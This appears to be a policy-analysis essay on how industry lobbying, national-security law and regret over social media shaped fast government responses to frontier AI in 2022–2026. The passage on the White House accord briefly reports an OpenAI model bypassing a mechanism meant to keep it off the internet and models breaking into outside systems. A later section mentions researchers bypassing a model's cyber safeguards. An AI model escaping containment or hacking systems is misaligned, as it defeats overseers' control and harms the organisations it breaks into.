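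Moral and commercial motives can reinforce one another. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the bans removed their legal competition. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI, casting scientists who feared catastrophe as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. The analogy explains why a request from both groups is powerful, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad, since Sunday bans might have been good policy regardless of who profited from them.

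A better guide to motives is how a company behaves once somebody proposes a specific rule.

### What companies did with actual bills

OpenAI was lobbying on the EU's AI Act before it released ChatGPT. In September 2022, legislators were considering whether to treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", the Act's most heavily regulated category of permitted uses. That month OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, although people could use it in risky ways. TIME published the paper in June 2023. The final Act does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. Eight days after asking senators for a licensing agency, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the remark within two days.

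OpenAI got only part of what it wanted, because legislators put separate duties on the models instead. American companies were not the only ones lobbying. In autumn 2023, France resisted binding rules, which matched the wishes of Mistral, a French start-up founded that spring. Mistral's adviser Cédric O had been France's digital minister until 2022. The binding rules survived, with lighter duties for open-source models, which Mistral made.

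#### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, provided a clearer test of this view. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

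OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, and OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, supported the bill. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest models even if they weren't used in risky settings, and could leave out smaller models that were just as dangerous.

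OpenAI's position on SB 1047 fits a desire for one national standard better than it fits fear, since no federal rule was close to passing. It fits poorly with the theory that companies wanted a barrier to rivals, because the bill exempted all but the richest developers. The veto is weaker evidence of capture than it looks, because prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, and well-known academics also opposed the bill. But SB 53, the law Newsom signed a year later, requires no outside audits, so the companies' opponents got much less than they had asked for.

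### How much influence companies have

OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in American politics, counted 158 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2022 and 451 in 2023. OpenAI raised its spending on federal lobbying from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Most of the 451 organisations did not develop frontier models, and many had different aims. The timing also suggests that much of the lobbying was a reaction to politicians' new interest in AI.

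Congressional hearing records offer similar evidence. Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses at AI hearings in 2017 and 102 in 2025, and industry's share of witnesses rose from 13 percent in the 2017–18 Congress to 37 percent in the Congress that began in 2025. The increase in industry's share did not coincide with Congress becoming interested in AI.

| Congress | Industry | Academia | Government | Other, including nonprofits |
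|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 13% | 26% | 35% | 26% |
| 2019–20 | 19% | 35% | 17% | 30% |
| 2021–22 | 28% | 19% | 25% | 28% |
| 2023–24 | 27% | 25% | 15% | 33% |
| From 2025 | 37% | 15% | 10% | 38% |

Industry's share of witnesses stayed flat in 2023–24, so companies spoke more often only because the total number of witnesses jumped. Their share had already doubled between 2017–18 and 2021–22, mostly before ChatGPT, and it did not rise again until Trump took office and federal policy moved away from regulation. This pattern counts somewhat against the claim that companies sped up the response and is more consistent with the claim that they steered it. Share of witnesses is a crude measure of influence, though, since Altman's single appearance probably mattered more than dozens of others.

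The most direct study of capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Kevin Wei and three colleagues (2024). They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about whether and how industry influences American rules on general-purpose AI. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, to weak regulation, or to regulation that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. They most often named these channels:

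- agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss (15 of 17 interviews);
- advocacy, such as lobbying (13);
- academic capture, for example through research funding (10);
- information management, or control over what officials know (9);
- cultural capture through status, in which officials defer to prestigious companies (7);
- media capture (7).

These numbers show how often experts mentioned a channel, not how strongly it works, and 17 people are too few to represent the field. Still, the ranking is informative. A company can set the agenda without campaign donations or secret meetings. If its staff know more about frontier models than anyone in government, it can influence policy just by answering officials' questions. Agenda-setting is also the channel a company could most plausibly use to speed up a government's response, by persuading officials that a problem is urgent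 while steering them towards the remedy it prefers.

The industry's election spending came later. In August 2025 its supporters launched Leading the Future, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections, with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own groups for state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. By the midterm campaign, AI companies and their investors were funding both sides of the debate over AI safeguards. None of this spending can have caused governments to move quickly in 2023, but a legislator considering a frontier safety bill in 2026 had to expect a well-funded opponent.

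### Asking again in 2026

The companies' public requests have changed with the political climate. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. Later that year, technology executives, many of whom had donated to Trump's inauguration fund, took turns praising him at a White House dinner. Axios' *Big Tech elite lavish praise on Trump at White House dinner* (2025) noted that the industry was then pressing for a hands-off approach.

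The companies disagreed over the next federal measure. In May 2026 the White House shelved a draft executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful models, but no licensing. Semafor reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, persuaded officials to drop it. OpenAI supported the order and was also seeking state rules, with the White House's approval.

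By mid-July the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all asked in writing for outside testing of frontier models. Axios compared the organisations the three leaders wanted to imitate. Sacks promoted a fourth option, the film industry's voluntary ratings.

| Supporter | Model | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator | A federal agency could block it from the first day |
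| Hassabis | FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers | Voluntary review first, possibly mandatory later |
| Altman | International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led forum would certify companies and countries, using access to models and markets as leverage |
| Sacks | Motion Picture Association, which rates films | None |

#### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a standards body for AI similar to FINRA, a private nonprofit that supervises brokers, is funded by them and is overseen by a federal agency, the SEC. The industry would provide most of the AI body's funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. In *Governance at a Crossroads*, Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025) had already recommended a public-private partnership to set standards, after interviewing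 technology executives, members of Congress and their staff.

The standards body would define a frontier model by its scores on a set of tests, whereas most existing laws use thresholds for computing power. At first, developers would voluntarily share each new model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test each model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception. It would update the tests about every three months. Once the process had been shown to work, a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States, including foreign models and those with public weights. Models below the frontier would be exempt. Hassabis added that the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

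Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the proposal. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* that Hassabis hoped to launch the body by the end of the year.

Developers would have much influence in such a body, because they would pay for it and help write its first tests. Hassabis anticipated part of this problem and wanted the body eventually to develop secret tests, partly so that companies could not train their models to pass them. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, arguing that FINRA works only because it enforces laws that Congress passed and because the SEC must approve its work. AI has no comparable statute or agency, so a copy of FINRA would lack the source of FINRA's authority.

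#### Zuckerberg's objection

The White House took up the idea, and in mid-August senior officials described a version of it to Trump and the main developers. In the week of 17 August, Trump called Zuckerberg, who raised concerns about the plan. Anonymous sources made the call public in early September, but they differ on how strongly he objected. Ramzanali and Lenhart repeat a report that he called a national AI regulator a flawed idea. *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026) reports that he did not ask Trump to drop the plan and argued only that the regulator's appointees should share the president's light-touch approach.

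The second version may describe the more effective form of lobbying, because a regulator whose members dislike regulation can exist for years without blocking anything. Zuckerberg took a firmer position in public. According to 张 in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*, a Chinese account of the call, he had written in August that any policy that might delay a model's release, even by a month, would seriously endanger America's lead over China. Sacks went further and compared a government regulator to a vehicle licensing office where models would queue for inspection. He praised film ratings for preventing more intrusive government intervention.

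Constantin (2026) points out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that the White House was by then choosing only between versions of self-regulation. Constantin also sees a pattern in which binding reviews become voluntary after officials hear from industry. The pattern is real, but Trump disliked AI regulation anyway, so it is hard to say how much persuasion he needed.

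#### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed six weeks after the call. Amodei, Brockman, Musk and Zuckerberg signed it, along with Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

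1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

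The accord creates no regulatory requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. The auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments gives a government the right to see the findings or stop a release. The text does mention that laws might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks treated it as a success in itself.

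Much of the accord described what the signatories were already doing. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that leading developers already had internal controls, but that these controls did not always work. The OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach that summer had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. Basu adds that on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Executives could also dismiss warnings from the kind of internal team the accord recommends.

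Zuckerberg seems to have been the main author of the Trump AI accord. Gold (2026, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*) traces the idea to a state dinner the week before, and Stan (2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*) cites reports that Zuckerberg then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

If these reports are right, this episode is the best evidence that industry involvement both sped up the government's response and weakened it. An executive who had resisted a regulator in August helped produce a federal response in about a week, and that response required nothing of his company.

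### Facebook and cryptocurrency firms also asked

Technology companies asked for rules well before ChatGPT. In March 2019 Zuckerberg wrote in *The Washington Post* that the internet needed new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and the transfer of data between services. Facebook later ran advertisements calling for new internet regulations. Congress passed no general law on any of the four subjects.

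Cryptocurrency firms asked for rules more insistently than AI companies did. In July 2022 the exchange Coinbase petitioned the SEC to write rules for digital assets, and the SEC refused in December 2023. The industry then spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. Congress passed the stablecoin law the industry wanted in 2025, but the broader law it sought was still stalled in the Senate in late 2026. Industry requests, even when backed by heavy spending, are not enough to make Congress act quickly.

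Timing might explain why AI companies had more influence than Facebook did. Facebook made its request fifteen years after its launch, when the parties already disagreed about what was wrong with social media and many people distrusted the company. OpenAI made its request within six months of ChatGPT's release, before either party had a settled position on AI. But the early request didn't produce a statute either. The results were pledges and orders that came from the White House, where one person could approve them. Companies seem able to speed up responses that need few people's consent, but those are also the easiest for a later president to discard.

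### So few developers

The small number of frontier developers may have helped governments move faster, whether or not the companies wanted rules. Four companies came to the White House in May 2023, three to Downing Street that month, and seven made the July commitments. Officials could quickly identify the companies that mattered and negotiate with all of them together. FINRA, by comparison, supervises more than 3,000 brokerage firms. A rule for a few large developers also leaves most businesses and voters unaffected, so fewer of them have a reason to oppose it.

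This explanation does not depend on the companies' goodwill. Italy could stop ChatGPT with an order to one company, and the Trump administration could make Anthropic suspend a model. Genetic engineering also fits the explanation, since it had few researchers and most of them shared one funder. Cryptocurrency fits as the opposite case, because nobody owns the Bitcoin network, so regulators had to work through exchanges.

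Social media is the difficult case for this view, because governments were slow to regulate it even though Facebook alone had most of the users in many countries. But a rule about what Facebook must remove affects what billions of people may say, which is why American courts and voters cared about it, while a rule about testing a model before release mainly affects the developer.

Concentration also makes it easier for the companies to organise. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake tend to defeat large groups whose members each have little, because every member of a small group has a reason to do its share. Six signatories could agree on an accord within days, while the public it was meant to protect was not represented. Concentration also helps governments only while few organisations can build a frontier model.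 Under Hassabis's plan, an American body could keep a failing model off the US market, but if the developer had already published the weights, the body could not recall the copies people had downloaded.

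## The view that national security and rivalry moved governments

On this view, governments act quickly when a technology looks like a weapon or a source of power over other states. Laws on defence, trade and emergencies already let the executive act without a vote, so officials who see a threat can respond within days.

The first evidence for this view, the United States' restriction of China's access to AI chips on 7 October 2022, came 54 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Neither public excitement about ChatGPT nor the scientists' letters of 2023 can have caused that measure, which gives this view one advantage over the explanations based on warnings, publicity and lobbying.

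### Securitisation

Political scientists call the process securitisation. As Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe it in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), someone with authority declares that a thing people value, usually the state itself, faces a threat to its survival. If the audience accepts this, the government can take measures that people would not normally tolerate, such as secret decisions or orders that bypass the legislature. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real, since an exaggerated danger can justify the same powers as a genuine one.

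American law makes such measures easy to take. In a 2025 article, the law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman use the term "presidential regulation" for presidents' use of their own powers to regulate the economy in ways Congress did not explicitly plan. In Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a review of the article gives two reasons why presidents might like this approach: courts have less scope to review a president's actions than an agency's, and the statute that generally requires agencies to publish proposed rules and invite comments does not apply to the president.

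### Chip controls before ChatGPT

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, issued the rules of October 2022. Companies needed a licence to sell China the fastest AI chips or the equipment for making advanced chips, and officials would normally refuse it. Americans also needed permission to help Chinese factories produce advanced chips, even if no American product was involved. Export law exempts the bureau from the usual consultation, so it invited comments only after issuing the rules. All the main parts were in force within two weeks.

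The bureau identified the controlled chips by their processing speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. Within about a month, Nvidia, the main American supplier, was offering Chinese customers a version with slower connections that fell outside the limits. The bureau rewrote these criteria a year later.

A second gap stayed open much longer. The rules covered only the shipment of chips, so a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent computing time on one in another country. On 15 November 2026 the bureau issued a rule on this kind of remote access, which *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) presents as bringing it into line with the controls on physical shipments. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the rule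 restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries.

Rivalry clearly motivated the rule's supporters. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar said the rule would help protect America's lead in the AI race. The timing was also partly due to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and returned later that month. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

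Moolenaar said China had been exploiting such loopholes for years. Security law helped the government start early but did not solve the pacing problem, because officials took four years to deal with a fairly obvious way around their own rule.

The chip controls are also a narrow kind of AI regulation. They restrict exporters to slow a competitor, but they don't require American developers to test models trained on the same chips.

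### The Defense Production Act and the 2024 memorandum

Biden's October 2023 reporting rules for American AI developers relied on a security law, the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it soon after the Korean War began so that the president could put military orders ahead of civilian ones and find out what industry could produce. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) notes that the law was 73 years old when Biden applied it to companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

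The Mercatus Center argued in January 2025 that important parts of the order overreached the president's authority and used the act beyond its intended scope. The objection has some force, because a law for securing military supplies is an odd basis for supervising commercial software. But the order defined the models it covered by dangers such as help with biological weapons, a plausible defence concern. Asking for information is also a mild use of the act. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but had not finished the rule when Trump repealed the order.

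On 24 October 2024 Biden also signed a national security memorandum that directed defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to help protect American developers from foreign spies. It made the US AI Safety Institute AI companies' main contact in government for safety testing, and gave the institute 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Other agencies were to run classified tests for cyber and nuclear dangers. A companion document prohibited some government uses of AI, such as removing humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

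The memorandum treated AI as both an asset to develop and a danger to limit. But it bound only federal agencies, so a developer could still refuse a test.

### The suspension of June 2026

Trump had repealed Biden's order, but security concerns turned his administration's attention back to frontier models after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes David Sacks, who later complained on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks conceded that there was some truth in the warning. If his account is right, a company executive supplied the claim of a threat, and officials accepted it. Anthropic's relations with the administration were already bad because the Pentagon had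 designated the company a security risk in a dispute over the use of AI in war.

The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June gives the government up to 30 days with a powerful model. An earlier draft would have given it up to 90. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

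The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) adds that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. This stops officials from using that section as a basis for licensing, but it does not limit their powers under other laws.

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards to block dangerous requests about cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass the safeguards. An official told Axios that the problem was with Mythos, but Anthropic says it was with Fable. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, noted reports that Amazon's findings made the White House worry about China gaining access.

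At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, reports that the company would need a licence to export either model or to give any foreign person inside the United States access to it. The second requirement follows from a long-standing principle of export law, which can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country. The licence requirement therefore covered foreign customers everywhere and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

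The order came three days after the models' release, whereas Italy had taken 120 days to act against ChatGPT.

#### The dispute over the evidence

An administration official told Axios that the government had first asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

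Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company said the bypass had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process.

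Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who also works for an AI security company, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that hardly anyone in his field saw a factual basis for the action. Officials may have had intelligence that outsiders did not, but the public evidence for the suspension was weak.

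#### OpenAI and the end of the restrictions

On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 government-approved customers for the time being. It added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI agreed without being forced to by an export order, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused a request.

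That same day the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had by then promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for government tests. It had also added a filter against Amazon's technique, though the filter blocked harmless requests more often.

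OpenAI released its model publicly on 9 July, after a Commerce Department testing centre had examined it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July reported that the administration had given a "green light", but a White House official said, "No such permission is required or granted." The restrictions lasted 18 days for Anthropic and 13 for OpenAI.

### Less accountable and less stable

Meyer and Sitaraman consider presidential regulation less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. Legislators have to compromise with one another, and agencies have to hear from the people a rule affects, but a president can choose which companies and experts to consult. Ramzanali and Lenhart apply this criticism to the events of June, when the government and two companies settled the terms of release in private talks, and competitors, customers and foreign governments had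 no formal way to object.

In August the administration reportedly completed the voluntary testing framework that Trump's order had called for, but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework, the suspension and the pressure on OpenAI amount to licensing without a law. It warns that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's, or give one political party early access, though it does not show that either has happened. It accepts that the suspension may have been legitimate, and calls for Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

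The record supports the charge that these policies were unstable. The reporting duty Biden imposed lasted less than fifteen months. In January 2025 his administration issued the first export controls on the weights of advanced models. Trump's administration announced in May, two days before companies had to comply, that it would drop them.

However, rules can last without a statute. NIH's guidelines on genetic engineering survived several changes of president, probably because NIH published them, consulted scientists and changed them through a known procedure. Congress could require the executive to do the same with its AI rules. The Jotwell review suggests that presidents regulate so much on their own mainly because Congress's interest and capacity have declined.

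### The atomic bomb and encryption

Nuclear weapons led to a statute faster than AI did. President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, 360 days after the bombing of Hiroshima. The act gave a new civilian commission ownership of the country's nuclear material and the plants that produced it. It also made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside government, and anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty. Private companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954.

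The lag grows to more than seven and a half years if we count from the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938. The government also had an advantage that it lacks with AI. It had built the bomb itself, so Congress could create a public monopoly without taking anything from companies, investors or millions of users.

The United States failed to establish international control of nuclear technology with its 1946 Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have run all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to one, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. According to another, the shock of the bomb made radical proposals respectable for a few years, until Cold War tension and secrecy gradually eroded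 support for them. Fear of a rival can thus help a government pass a domestic law while making an agreement with that rival harder to reach.

The comparison has limits, and Hatz lists several of them. A nuclear weapon has one purpose, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also harder to detect, and private companies do much of the research.

Security concerns also prompted a fast government response to the internet. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it generally required a licence. These controls were already in force when CERN opened the web in April 1993. Two weeks earlier, the Clinton administration had announced the Clipper chip. The NSA had designed the chip to encrypt telephone calls while letting the government obtain the keys, and few people wanted it.

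US export controls weakened encryption on the early web. Netscape sold Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and gave most foreigners one with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the domestic version had 2⁸⁸ times as many. In 1995 a French researcher used spare time on academic computers to break a message protected by the export version in eight days.

American firms complained that they could not export strong encryption and that foreign competitors would sell it instead. In 1996 Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls, and in January 2000 the department removed most of the restrictions. The government took nearly seven years after the web opened to the public to relax its encryption controls in response to business, whereas it lifted the controls on Fable in less than three weeks.

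Security law has also produced quick measures for other technologies. Congress passed the TikTok law seven weeks after members introduced the first version. In August 2022 the US Treasury used emergency powers to sanction Tornado Cash, a service that hid the origin of cryptocurrency payments, partly because North Korean hackers had used it. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded those powers. Security law therefore cannot by itself explain why the overall response to AI was faster than the response to social media or cryptocurrency.

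### The race with China as a spur and a brake

Rivalry can also stop governments from regulating. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable*. In May 2026 Trump dropped the earlier draft of his executive order amid fears that it would hand China the lead. Lawfare considered the draft about as mild as a serious response could be, and quoted a source who said that Trump simply "hates regulation". He signed a weaker version within weeks. The same rivalry featured in arguments both for and against the order.

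Parekh cites the French president, Emmanuel Macron, who warned that Europe may have the best regulations in the world and nothing to regulate if all the leading companies are American or Chinese. The European Commission has also been asking what Europe would lose by adopting tougher rules if no other government followed.

Governments had treated AI as a race for years before ChatGPT. *How the State Built This AI Moment*, in The New Atlantis, describes how they had funded research and published national strategies since at least 2017, hoping to gain economic and military strength. On this reading, rivalry led states to promote AI before they regulated it.

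People usually use the argument about China to support restrictions on foreigners rather than duties on American developers. They used it to support the chip controls, for instance, and to oppose testing requirements. But even chip policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argue that such sales keep China dependent on American technology, while opponents say they help China catch up.

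The June suspension does not fit easily into this pattern. It was legally a restriction on foreigners, but it took an American company's best products off the market. Stamos said that if the administration wanted to beat China, this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do". The government briefly feared a dangerous model more than it feared falling behind, but the fear of falling behind may be one reason it gave way so soon.

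### Rules with other purposes

National security concerns explain the measures on chips and the most capable models much better than they explain the rest of AI law. Italy acted against ChatGPT over privacy and children's access. The EU's AI Act grew out of product safety and fundamental rights, and it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each member state, which helps explain why the EU had to rely on slow legislation while an American president could sign an order.

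China is a partial exception. Its 2023 Interim Measures ban AI output that endangers national security or incites people to overthrow the state, so a rule about chatbot content can also be a security measure there. The measures also direct officials to give equal weight to development and security, and the agencies softened the draft while Chinese companies were trying to catch up with OpenAI. Labels on AI-made images are harder to explain by rivalry with the United States, since they mostly protect the people who see the images.

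Treating AI as a security problem can push other concerns aside. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

In the United States, the politics of consumer rules differ from those of frontier AI rules. The Trump administration's legislative plan for AI asks Congress for new laws on child safety and AI-enabled fraud, and would let states keep their powers over child protection and consumer fraud. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* finds that the plan's deregulatory core is narrower and concerns the development of frontier AI. Politicians who say that rules on frontier developers would help China can therefore support rules to protect children from chatbots.

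## The view that earlier regret and existing law made speed possible

When ChatGPT appeared, many politicians already believed that governments had left social media alone for too long. They also had privacy laws, AI strategies and draft rules to work with. On this view, regret gave them a reason to act early, and existing law let them act quickly. The two claims need separate evidence because either could be true without the other.

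### Regret over social media

Senator Richard Blumenthal said at the May 2023 Senate hearing where Altman asked for regulation that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had to act on AI before the threats became real. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* quotes the remark and warns that letting AI companies write their own rules would repeat the mistake made with online platforms. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, drew the same comparison that September.

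European officials tended to express this regret more generally. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that leaders had regulated earlier technologies after the fact, but had to develop rules for AI alongside the technology.

Politicians can express regret about social media without acting on it, so a vote or a draft that changed because of that regret would be better evidence. In one of a few possible examples, the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn had briefly backed a compromise version of the ban, but turned against it because Congress had still not passed laws on children's online safety and privacy. Frustration over social media therefore affected a vote on AI, though the vote only preserved state laws and created no federal rule.

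Two bills from 2023 also show the influence of social media. Two days after Altman's hearing, Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch introduced a bill for a Digital Platform Commission. Bennet had proposed such a body for online platforms the year before, and the new version covered AI as well. In June, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed to deny generative AI companies the Section 230 protection that social media companies had. Neither bill became law.

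The EU AI Act's duties on the most capable models resemble those that the Digital Services Act had placed on the largest platforms a year earlier, and both laws use the term "systemic risk". But legislators may have borrowed the idea because it was already available, rather than out of regret over Facebook.

Regret doesn't explain the timing of the response well. It was already common by 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, yet governments still imposed hardly any duties on the developers of GPT-2 and GPT-3. It also led to little action in Congress, even though members expressed it openly. If regret were enough to move legislators, the first result should have been a general law on social media. Regret probably made waiting harder to defend once ChatGPT had put AI on the agenda.

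### Did politicians learn the wrong lesson?

ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, argued in January 2025 that the comparison with social media is a false equivalence. In its view, early regulation would have improved the online world only if people had agreed on what that world should look like and how to reach it, and if the rules had then worked as intended, and it doubts that any of these conditions would have been met.

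People disagreed about how much content platforms should remove, and about other goals too. A ban on using personal data for advertising would have protected privacy, but users might have had to pay for the services. People who agree on a goal can still disagree about the means. ITIF thinks Congress should have passed a national privacy law years ago, but members remain deadlocked over whether individuals may sue, whether the law should override state laws, and whether companies need consent in advance. Rules can also backfire. According to ITIF, regulation meant to reduce online sex trafficking can endanger sex workers.

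The objection is persuasive for rules about what people may post, but weaker for rules that only give outsiders information. Belli recalls that around 2017 social media companies began letting external researchers use internal data, but could withdraw that access at any time. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. Twitter ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and the next year Meta closed a tool that researchers used to monitor Facebook and Instagram. Guaranteeing access by law would not have required anyone to decide which posts were harmful, and the EU eventually did so in the Digital Services Act.

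Several early rules on frontier AI are of this kind, including the reporting duties Biden imposed and California's SB 53. So legislators could learn something from social media without knowing which content rules would have worked. Belli still sees the old mistake in SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, because both rely mainly on companies to choose their own tests and report the results.

### What stood ready before ChatGPT

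In May 2019 the OECD's members and six other countries adopted principles on AI, calling for systems to be transparent, secure and accountable. The principles were not binding, but they defined an AI system, which legislators need to do early and often argue about at length. The OECD revised the definition in November 2023, and EU negotiators settled on similar wording for the AI Act.

In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, required NIST to develop a voluntary framework that organisations could use to find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. NIST published it on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, but had done nearly all the work before the release. In his executive order that October, Biden used the 2020 law's definition of AI and asked NIST for a generative AI companion to the framework.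 Officials could therefore extend an existing document instead of starting a new one.

#### The EU's draft of April 2021

The European Commission had prepared a full bill, dated 21 April 2021, that sorted AI systems by intended use. It proposed banning a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring by public authorities, and imposing strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and credit scoring. For a chatbot outside those categories, the main duty was to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine.

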